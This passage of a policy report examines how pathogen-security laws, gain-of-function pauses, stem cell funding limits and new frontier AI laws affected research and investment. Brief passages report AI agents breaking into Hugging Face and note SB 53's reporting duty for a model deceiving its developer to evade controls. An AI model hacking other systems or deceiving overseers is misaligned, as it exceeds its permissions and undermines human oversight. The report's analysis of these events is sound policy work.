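In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. Congress responded with two security laws, which *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes in detail. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose such as research, and barred several groups, including convicted felons, from handling listed pathogens and toxins. A 2002 law required laboratories to register with the government, limit access, submit to inspections and put their staff through security checks. By the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people had approval. The 2002 law now also covers synthetic genetic material that can produce a listed virus, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

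In 2010, Dias and colleagues examined the laws' effect on research by counting scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola. The number of papers published each year rose, more organisations took part, and new scientists entered the field, so the laws did not stall research as measured by total output.

Output per dollar looks much worse. The table gives Morse's figures for the average number of papers per million dollars of research funding, including papers on *Klebsiella*, a common bacterium that the laws don't cover.

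| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Total output could rise because the government was spending so much more. NIH's budget for biodefence research grew from about $50 million in 2001 to over $1.5 billion in 2004. If a field's funding grows tenfold while each paper costs five times as much, the field still publishes twice as many papers.

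The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reported the anthrax figures as evidence against the laws, but the laws can't account for the whole increase, because *Klebsiella* papers became more expensive too. After allowing for that, the rise is about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Morse adds that the analysis did not consider what kind of research scientists were doing. Experiments on animals in high-security laboratories cost far more than experiments in a dish, and the new money may have paid for more animal experiments. A field that receives so much money so quickly will probably also spend some of it on buildings and training before it publishes anything.

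Scientists' accounts suggest the laws caused part of the increase. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of researchers working with the listed pathogens said they had spent research money on security upgrades, and over 20% said the rules affected their collaborations. Some well-known scientists publicly gave up the work, and many newcomers didn't stay long. Yet in a later survey, 93% of researchers agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens.

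Collaboration with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but shrank in anthrax research that did not use live, virulent bacteria, where the security rules should have mattered least. The burden of compliance doesn't easily explain this pattern. Scientists may have avoided the subject because they weren't sure what the law allowed, or the change may have had nothing to do with the law.

The laws' effect on safety is no easier to measure. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, and only one confirmed loss in 3,412 transfers of material, but nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without the laws. The government came to think it had been too strict with the less dangerous pathogens, which were at first under the same rules as the most dangerous ones. After a presidential order in 2010, officials selected 13 agents for the tightest security.

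### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

Biologists use the term "gain of function" for any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property, but in policy debates it usually means making a pathogen deadlier or easier to spread. In 2011, two teams reported that they had altered a bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) recounts how the researchers and many of their colleagues agreed in January 2012 to pause such work for 60 days and ended up pausing it for a year.

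The US government imposed its own pause on 17 October 2014, after federal laboratories had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu virus with a deadly one. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It also halted work under contract and asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The National Institutes of Health first identified 18 projects that might be affected, according to the US health department's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014). Discover magazine later reported that 21 studies had lost funding.

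An agency head could exempt research from the pause if it was urgently necessary for public health or national security. NIH made exceptions for ten projects, five on influenza and five on MERS, so about half of the affected projects could resume before the pause ended. Some of the MERS researchers were adapting the virus to infect mice so that they could test vaccines and drugs. Without the exceptions, a rule meant to prevent pandemics would have delayed preparations such as these tests.

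HHS expected the policy review to take 12 months. It took 38, until NIH lifted the funding pause on 19 December 2017 in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). From then on, HHS had to review any proposal likely to create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Over the next seven years it reviewed only four proposals. It approved two with changes, funded the less dangerous part of a third and rejected the fourth.

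Four reviews could mean that the rule deterred scientists from proposing such work, or that officials failed to recognise it. Epstein cites a survey in which 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create pathogens of this kind. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the work escaped review. Nobody can measure how much research the rule prevented without knowing which research it covered.

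The same problem made the policy highly controversial politically. NIH had decided that coronavirus research it funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell outside both the pause and the later reviews. When Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan, critics accused the agency of having funded gain-of-function work. There is still no conclusive evidence of where the virus came from.

On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. He gave officials 120 days to write one, but they took about 14 months. The policy of July 2026 permanently ends federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, such as those that could help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system. Offenders could lose federal life-science grants for five years. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects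 suspended in 2025 would stay suspended. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to drugs. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, told the site that the policy might prove too loose or too strict in practice.

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that agencies planned to implement the policy in mid-November. The American Society for Microbiology objected that its broad categories would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. According to the policy, scientists remain free to develop essential medical products, but a researcher who can't tell whether an experiment counts as essential may still choose another subject.

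The 2014 pause listed three viruses, while later policies described dangerous results. A list is easy to follow but misses new pathogens. A description can cover ones that nobody has made yet, but scientists then have to predict an experiment's result before doing it. Some of them complained that this was impossible, much as the California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers couldn't test a model before training it. Epstein replies that it makes no sense to finish an experiment to find out whether anyone should have started it. That is right if the experiment could cause a pandemic, but the 40 suspended projects suggest that officials working from a broad description may also stop a lot of safer research.

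### Stem cells from human embryos

The last restriction was ethical rather than a safety rule, but it is useful here because its effects are unusually easy to measure. Embryonic stem cells can turn into any kind of cell in the body. When scientists first isolated human ones in 1998, they had to destroy embryos. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research on these cells only if they came from cell lines (colonies grown from a single embryo) that already existed. Scientists could still study newer lines with private or state money if they kept that work separate from federally funded work.

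Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, compared this field with RNA interference, a way of switching genes off that American scientists also pioneered in 1998 but that no special policy restricted. They counted the papers that cited the founding work in each field, and separated those by American scientists from those by scientists elsewhere.

To see how the comparison works, suppose that American and foreign scientists each publish 100 papers a year on RNA interference, which the policy doesn't restrict, and 100 on stem cells, which it does. A few years after the policy, foreign scientists publish 200 in each field, while Americans publish 160 on RNA interference and 120 on stem cells. Americans have fallen to 80% of the foreign total in RNA interference, probably because science is growing faster abroad, and to 60% in stem cells. The policy is responsible only for the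 difference between 80% and 60%, which is 40 papers a year, or a quarter of the 160 stem cell papers Americans would otherwise have published.

By this measure, American stem cell research was 51% below the expected level in 2001 and 59% below it in 2002 and 2003. The shortfall narrowed to 29% for 2004–07 as a whole, and by 2007 it was too small to distinguish from chance.

The recovery was uneven. Papers from the 25 leading American research universities fell by about a third on average and then almost caught up, while papers from other American institutions fell by 46% and only partly recovered. The leading universities could raise private money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. It kept this work separate from its federally funded laboratories. American scientists also worked with colleagues in countries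 with looser rules, and papers from these partnerships fell only in 2001. State governments also helped, but their first research grants came in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

Some scientists turned to other work. Fred Gage, who studied how stem cells become brain cells, cut back partly because of the time the restrictions took up. "I'm limiting my effort in this field", he told The Scientist in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*.

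The policy alone cannot easily explain the drop in 2001. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to produce a paper, so most papers published in 2001 must have come from work that began before August. They suggest that uncertainty about the new president's decision may have discouraged scientists. The comparison also exaggerates the American loss if foreign governments spent more on stem cells because the United States was hesitating. Scientists in China, India and Brazil told one researcher that American reluctance was a reason to enter the field.

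*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), however, concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. It counted every paper on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010 and found that Americans contributed to 34% of them, the same share as in RNA interference.

The two findings are compatible. Only 42 of the 1,847 papers came out in the first five years, so even a severe early loss would hardly change the American share of the total. Furman and colleagues found a loss while the field was small, and Vakili and colleagues found that it didn't last. But a few years' delay can matter a great deal to a patient waiting for treatment, even if the number of papers later catches up.

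The policy reduced the work it targeted. American scientists published relatively less on creating new cell lines, although such work made up less than a tenth of the field. Research also became concentrated in states that funded it, especially California and Massachusetts.

Vakili and colleagues also looked at countries with stricter rules, such as Germany and Italy, where the law restricted the research itself and not only its funding. These countries produced 25% of the papers on RNA interference but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells. The law may not explain the whole gap, because public disapproval may also have kept some scientists away. Still, the gap is much larger than any lasting one in the United States, where scientists could avoid the restriction by finding other funding.

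### Did the research stop, slow down, move or change subject?

| Restriction | Whom it covered | How long it lasted | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Volunteers at first, then scientists with NIH money | A 7-month pause, then guidelines that NIH soon relaxed | Some experiments stopped briefly, others slowed or changed method, and the field then grew quickly |
| Pathogen security laws | Everyone in the United States who held listed pathogens | Since 2001–02 | Total output rose, but each paper cost more |
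| Gain-of-function pause | Scientists with federal money | 38 months | About 21 projects stopped, and 10 received exceptions |
| Gain-of-function order and policy | Scientists with federal money | Since May 2025 | Agencies suspended 40 projects, and the wider effect is unknown |
| Stem cell funding limits | Scientists with federal money | 2001–09 | American work fell behind for several years, then recovered with private, state and foreign help |

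None of these restrictions ended a whole field. They did stop particular experiments, sometimes for years, as restrictions on dangerous experiments are supposed to. The more worrying losses were in work nobody had meant to prevent, such as the tuberculosis projects and stem cell research at universities without rich donors.

Money explains much of the difference between the cases. Anthrax research grew under strict rules because the government covered the extra costs many times over. Stem cell research recovered first where universities could replace the federal money they were not allowed to use. A government that imposes expensive safety requirements could therefore avoid some of the slowdown by helping to pay for them, at least for researchers who can't afford them.

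### Pauses with an exit and pauses without one

A scientist who expects a pause to last a few months can analyse old data, keep the team together and resume the research afterwards. If nobody knows when the pause will end, a graduate student has to find another subject, and a university has to decide whether to build a separate laboratory. An open-ended pause can therefore do damage even if the government lifts it sooner than people feared.

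The recombinant DNA pause ended unusually well. The scientists who called for it also organised the meeting to reconsider it, and many of them wanted to resume their experiments. The meeting produced a graded set of precautions, so biologists could find out which ones an experiment required and put them in place. NIH could later relax the rules as evidence came in, without another fight over whether the research should happen.

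In the later cases, announcing a time limit did not ensure that it was met. The 60-day pause on bird flu experiments lasted a year, the 12-month review took more than three times as long as planned, and officials given 120 days needed about 14 months. In the two government pauses, scientists had to wait until officials agreed on a new policy, and nothing happened automatically when officials were late. A government could instead let a pause expire unless it voted for an extension. That would put pressure on officials to finish on time, but if they didn't, dangerous experiments could resume without new safeguards.

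These cases don't prove that stating how a restriction will end makes it harmless. A short pause is easier to promise when scientists expect to settle the question quickly, as they largely did with recombinant DNA. No experiment could settle the dispute about destroying embryos, so that restriction lasted until a new president lifted it in 2009. An AI moratorium that ended only when developers could show their systems were safe might be short or very long, depending on whether anyone found a way to show it.

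### Why funding conditions would have less hold on AI

NIH could enforce its guidelines because most academic biologists needed its grants. The guidelines didn't bind private companies, although many followed them voluntarily. Epstein notes that the later gain-of-function policies have the same limit, and that extending them to private research would require new legislation or regulations. The July 2026 policy leaves that problem to a group of officials from several agencies.

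OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train frontier models mainly with money from investors and customers. If the government attached safety conditions only to research grants, it would restrict university scientists, including some who look for dangers in those models, but not the companies. The stem cell limits had a milder version of this effect, in that the universities with the most private money recovered best.

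The pathogen laws are a closer model for regulating frontier AI, because they cover anyone who possesses a listed agent, regardless of who funds the research. A law based on compute could cover anyone who uses enough chips. It might also be easier to enforce, because anyone who wants thousands of advanced chips has to buy or rent them, whereas Morse points out that someone with microbiological training can isolate many of the listed agents from nature. But a compute threshold becomes outdated quickly, so officials would probably have to revise it more often than the list of pathogens, which they must review at least every two years.

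## What happened where frontier AI laws took effect?

By December 2026, two sets of rules were binding on the private companies that train frontier AI models: California's SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. The rules already in force are recent, but they have applied long enough to check the boldest predictions about companies closing or leaving.

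### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law firm ZwillGen gives the new law's starting date as 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue in the previous year, including affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million.

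Every covered developer must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, with basic details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also include a summary of its risk assessments and publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does to prevent one. Every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the danger from models it uses internally. Developers also must not punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

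Each company writes its own framework, and the law holds the company to it. This gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible, because the state can fine them for breaking an ambitious promise but not for declining to make one. The law counters this incentive slightly by requiring companies to publish a new version within 30 days of any material change, with a justification.

The penalties are small. Only the Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, and the penalty clause names only large developers. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to California State Assembly staff.

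Legislators also narrowed the kinds of incident that developers must report within 15 days. Developers must report the theft of a model, or loss of control over one, only if someone is injured or killed. They must also report harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. The only other incident they must report is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

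These definitions mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, but the law, which was meant to warn officials about emerging dangers, did not require it to. Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

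People also disagree about whether the state can check what companies report. Singer and colleagues call the law's approach "trust but verify" because it lets companies design their own precautions and gives government bodies ways to check them. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law does not require audits or give officials a right to inspect laboratories, which supports the objection.

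### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally stricter than California's law, but legislators amended it to resemble California's after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. The act now uses the same thresholds for computation and revenue, and requires the same kind of safety framework. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also delayed enforcement until January 2027.

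New York will be stricter than California in a few ways. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers will have to register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of its costs, and the office can add reporting duties.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish frameworks from January 2028 and must hire an independent auditor every year from then on. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. This avoids one problem with the credit-rating agencies, though the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

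The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's framework requirements, not whether the framework is good enough to prevent a catastrophe. An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to unredacted documents but lets the developer forbid them from taking notes or making copies. This restriction protects secrets but could make a thorough audit harder.

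These laws are also a small test of the complaint that state regulation would become an unworkable patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes their common template as effectively a national standard, although the agencies, audits and whistleblower rules differ. All three laws give a developer 24 hours to warn the authorities if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For other incidents, a company that reports to all three states within 72 hours meets every deadline, so the differences add work without making the laws conflict.

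### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act regulates more models and more kinds of harm. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document how it works, give the companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

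Open-source developers are exempt from some of the basic paperwork, but not if their models are among the most capable.

The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is an accepted way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter's deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The chapter also calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions.

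*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the EU code with six American state bills. All of them require developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and reduce them. The EU code also covers dangers the state bills leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights.

The EU differs most in enforcement. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. The Commission can also demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, which gives the EU a form of blocking power in addition to its disclosure rules. But developers don't need approval before they train or release a model.

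| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵, or by designation |
| Revenue line for heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 | No, but the code asks for outside evaluation |
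| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

### The White House Accord

The federal government chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI) together with the heads of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls and audits. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent outsider should also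 check the controls, and a board committee should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

As written, parts of this go further than the state laws. The outside auditor has to judge whether the controls work, whereas an Illinois auditor judges whether the company complied. The first layer also calls for companies to keep their models from hacking into other systems, which is what happened at Hugging Face.

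But nobody can fine a company for ignoring the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei calling the accord only "a start" and David Sacks crediting Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord leaves open whether its measures will become law, so companies might follow it partly to avoid stricter rules. There is no legal duty to compare the accord with, so it can't show whether binding rules deter research.

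### How much does compliance cost?

The best-known cost estimates for AI laws concern what the EU calls high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than frontier models. A 2021 study for the European Commission by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies estimated the cost of a quality management system, the procedures and records a company uses to check its own work. A company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

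The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the draft Act, used these figures to warn that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000. It estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. CEPS researchers replied that the Center had applied the highest costs too widely, because many companies already had some of the necessary procedures and most AI systems would not count as high-risk.

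Even the highest figure is tiny for a frontier developer. Setting up and maintaining the system would cost €401,400 in the first year, or very roughly $450,000. That is 0.045% of a $1 billion annual research budget, but 45% of a small company's $1 million budget. The small company might not survive the first year, although the cost would fall to about 8% of its budget in later years.

This is a reason to exempt small companies, as the state laws largely do. A company with a $1 million research budget can't train a model with anywhere near 10²⁶ operations, so SB 53 doesn't cover it. The fixed costs that made GDPR hard on small firms are much less of a problem under a law with a high threshold.

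A real frontier developer will pay far more than $450,000, because it also has to test its models and protect them from theft. But even a bill a hundred times larger, at $45 million, would be only 4.5% of the $1 billion budget, too little to end the research. A delay could soon cost more. The developer spends about $2.7 million a day on research, so a rule that left its researchers and chips idle for just over two weeks would waste another $45 million. The main cost of an approval rule would therefore probably come from delay, which these estimates don't measure.

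Much of what SB 53 requires also adds little to what the leading developers would have spent anyway, because they were already doing it. They can put the required information in the system cards, or technical descriptions, that they already publish with new models. The law probably does add work for lawyers and make promises harder to abandon.

The cost of liability is harder to estimate. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns developers that an audit report could guide regulators or become evidence in a lawsuit. An audit that costs a few million dollars might therefore expose a company to a much larger bill. But it might also catch a problem before it hurts anyone, and so prevent a lawsuit.

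### Why the EU postponed part of its law

The high-risk duties at the centre of that argument about costs have not started. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before many of them were due. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

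When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it pointed out that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards explaining how to comply, and that some countries had not appointed the authorities that would supervise companies. It also wanted to lower businesses' compliance costs and make European companies more competitive.

Critics of AI regulation can fairly cite this as evidence that the EU passed a law before it was ready to apply it. Companies had to prepare for requirements that officials had not finished explaining, and that uncertainty may deter investors more than a clear rule would. The delay gives officials time to explain the rules, but it also prolongs the uncertainty, and companies that prepared on time benefit less from the money they spent.

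The delay to the high-risk duties is much weaker evidence about frontier safety. The Omnibus didn't change the starting date of the duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission gained its power to fine their developers in August 2026 as planned. The two sets of duties also deal with different problems. When a bank uses a frontier model to decide who gets a loan, the high-risk duties are about whether that use is accurate, fair and properly supervised. They would apply even if the bank used a simple model that could never help anyone build a weapon. The frontier duties are about what the model itself might do wherever it is used, so postponing the high-risk duties doesn't affect a test of whether the model can help to make a virus.

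The Act's wide scope has political origins. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano argue in *Empires of Exceptionalism* that the EU needed a binding law to stop its members from adopting conflicting ones and to restrain governments that might use AI oppressively. They also believe the EU wanted to slow AI down so that European companies could catch up. They expected officials to deal with failures quietly, through selective enforcement or technical committees. The Omnibus was a more open retreat than that, because legislators had to amend the law.

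### Did companies close or leave?

Encina Advisors predicted in 2024 that SB 1047 would make substantial portions of California's AI industries close or move. SB 53 is less strict than SB 1047, so its effects can't disprove that prediction, but they are evidence about the broader claim that any safety law would drive the industry away.

Investment has grown sharply. In September 2025, the month Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $183 billion. It went public in November 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, more than nine times as much, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025. A year later, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, Basu reports. Both companies still have their headquarters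 in San Francisco.

Fear of catastrophe didn't deter investors either. Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI did postpone its share sale, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it would wait until it could make confident decisions about safety.

Releases also continued. In the eleven months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, and OpenAI introduced a wide range of products at a single event in September. The number of new companies is weaker evidence of the law's effect. A start-up has no duties under SB 53 until it trains a frontier model, and no heavy ones until the year after its revenue passes $500 million, so there was little reason to expect the law to affect whether people founded start-ups.

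Europe was already far behind in producing notable AI models when its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Stanford's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. The duties can't have caused that earlier gap, though investors may already have been worrying about them.

Some large investments in European AI companies followed. In July 2025, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, joined other executives in asking the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. In September, a month after the duties began, Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, about double its June 2024 valuation. In March 2026, AMI Labs, a new Paris company co-founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, raised about $1 billion. These deals show that investors will still back an AI company in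 the EU, but not how many smaller companies failed to find money. Some of the investors may also have wanted a European supplier enough to tolerate a heavy regulatory burden.

### Models that reached Europe late

Europeans have often had to wait for AI products, and opponents of regulation sometimes blame the AI Act. The best-known delays came before the Act's frontier duties applied. Anthropic's Claude chatbot became available in the EU in May 2024, ten months after its public launch in the United States and Britain. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU in February 2025, nearly three months after its launch elsewhere. Apple held back several AI features in the EU until spring 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

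Meta has gone furthest in withholding models from Europe. In 2024, it denied European developers access to its models that could process images, complaining that regulators were unpredictable. Its main dispute with them was about training on Europeans' posts, which data protection law covers.

These delays hurt people who wanted the products, and they support the claim that European regulation as a whole slows releases. But they don't measure the effect of frontier safety duties. A company that postpones a product because it may break privacy law would have the same problem without the AI Act. The late releases in Europe also didn't halt the research, because people elsewhere were already using the models.

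In one of the clearest cases of a government keeping frontier models from Europeans, the US issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked people who weren't American citizens from using Mythos and Fable, CSIS reports. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Its restricted release in April led the White House to consider requiring government review before such models came out, but the order it issued in June made the review voluntary. So the administration opposed state safety laws but was willing to restrict who could use a model once the danger looked like a national security problem.

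### How investors reacted to an AI order

Stock prices can reveal effects too small to show up as closures. In an event study, economists compare how prices move just after some news with how they would normally move. Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, applied this method to President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. Among many other measures, the order required developers to report on the training and testing of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

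Shen sorted companies into five groups by how often managers and analysts used AI terms in conference calls. Over the ten trading days after the order, the shares of the most exposed group did 1.84% worse than those of the least exposed, adjusted for the whole market. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 80 tries. The gap shrank when Shen left out the large companies, which suggests that investors expected the rules to fall mainly on them. After the launch of ChatGPT, the most exposed group instead did 1.49% better.

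If companies worth $1 trillion lose 1.84% of their value, they lose $18.4 billion, far more than it costs to send reports to the government. Investors may have taken the order as a sign of stricter rules to come. If so, a light rule imposed a cost that no estimate of compliance costs would include.

But the fall may have had other causes. Two days after the order, the Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged, which affected some kinds of company more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't on the stock market, and a company that talks about AI a lot may only be buying it rather than developing it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released R1. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, which swamped any recovery in prices that the revocation might have caused.

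Shen also finds signs that regulatory uncertainty makes raising money more expensive. From 2009 to 2024, shares of the large companies most exposed to AI earned about 0.7 to 1 percentage point a month more than shares of the least exposed, after adjustments for standard risks. Shen interprets this gap as the extra return investors demand for the risk that governments will turn against AI, but investors may simply have been surprised by how well AI did. An estimate from option prices, which reflect what investors expected in advance, gives a smaller but still positive gap. Another method, meant to account for risks the others miss, mostly gives gaps too small to distinguish from chance.

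Economists can't yet study SB 53's effect on venture capital as thoroughly as they have studied GDPR's. The law has been in force for only eleven months, and the few developers it covers raise money in a handful of enormous deals, so one deal closing a month late could change the result.

### Growth under a light rule

The boom in California is good evidence against the claim that SB 53 halted frontier research. A halt would have been obvious even without a comparison group, but developers kept releasing models and investors kept paying for them.

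A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed in such rapid growth. Suppose investors put $50 billion into a group of AI companies one year and $95 billion the next, after a law takes effect. If they would have invested $100 billion without the law, it has reduced the companies' funding by 5%, even though funding rose by 90%. By Todd's estimates, the frontier companies' revenue growth varies so much from year to year that a 5% loss would be almost impossible to detect. The law could also have had a small positive effect, for example by making customers trust the companies more, and that would be just as hard to detect.

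Developers may also have adjusted to SB 53 before it took effect, since they knew what it would require at least three months ahead. Investors had reason to doubt that the law would last, because the President ordered a campaign against state AI laws in December 2025, weeks before it took effect. A draft federal bill would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). If investors expected the federal government to override SB 53, their calm is weak evidence of how they would react to a permanent law.

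SB 53's supporters include people who usually distrust regulation. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, praises the law for requiring disclosure rather than imposing technical requirements or approval before release. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes quickly. Their approval is consistent with the evidence that the law has not been very burdensome, but that approval depends on the law staying light.

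Politics also limited which laws can be studied. CSIS finds that the heaviest state bills failed, while more modest ones that followed what companies already did became law. The newer bills omit SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. New York dropped mandatory outside evaluation before signing the RAISE Act, and California's legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. The American record therefore consists almost entirely of rules that companies could accept, which makes it poor evidence for predicting the effect of an approval rule.

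Stricter bills are on the way. Newsweek reports that California legislators opened their new session with proposals on recursive self-improvement and independent oversight of frontier developers. CSIS hopes that states will test ideas for a federal law, and they can show which definitions work and which reports officials find useful. Comparing states will reveal less about how a law affects research, because SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law all cover the same few developers.

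## How do safety requirements change what AI developers work on?

Investment in frontier AI kept growing after SB 53 took effect, but a company can grow while moving researchers from capabilities to safety. If a developer with 950 capabilities researchers and 50 safety researchers moved 100 people from capabilities to safety, it would lose about a tenth of its capabilities staff and triple its safety staff. Safety may improve less than the increase in staff suggests, because an expert in training larger models may need months to become good at testing whether models deceive people.

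### What managers said they would do

Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, ran a randomised experiment on 1,245 American managers in health care, retail and transport. All of them first read that early adopters of AI were starting to profit from it. A control group then read that managers should think about issues such as bias, safety and privacy. Each of the others read about one of four kinds of regulation instead:

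- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress that would have made companies disclose how their AI systems worked and what effects they had
- the approach of the federal agency that regulated the manager's industry
- existing laws on matters such as negligence and discrimination
- California's new privacy law

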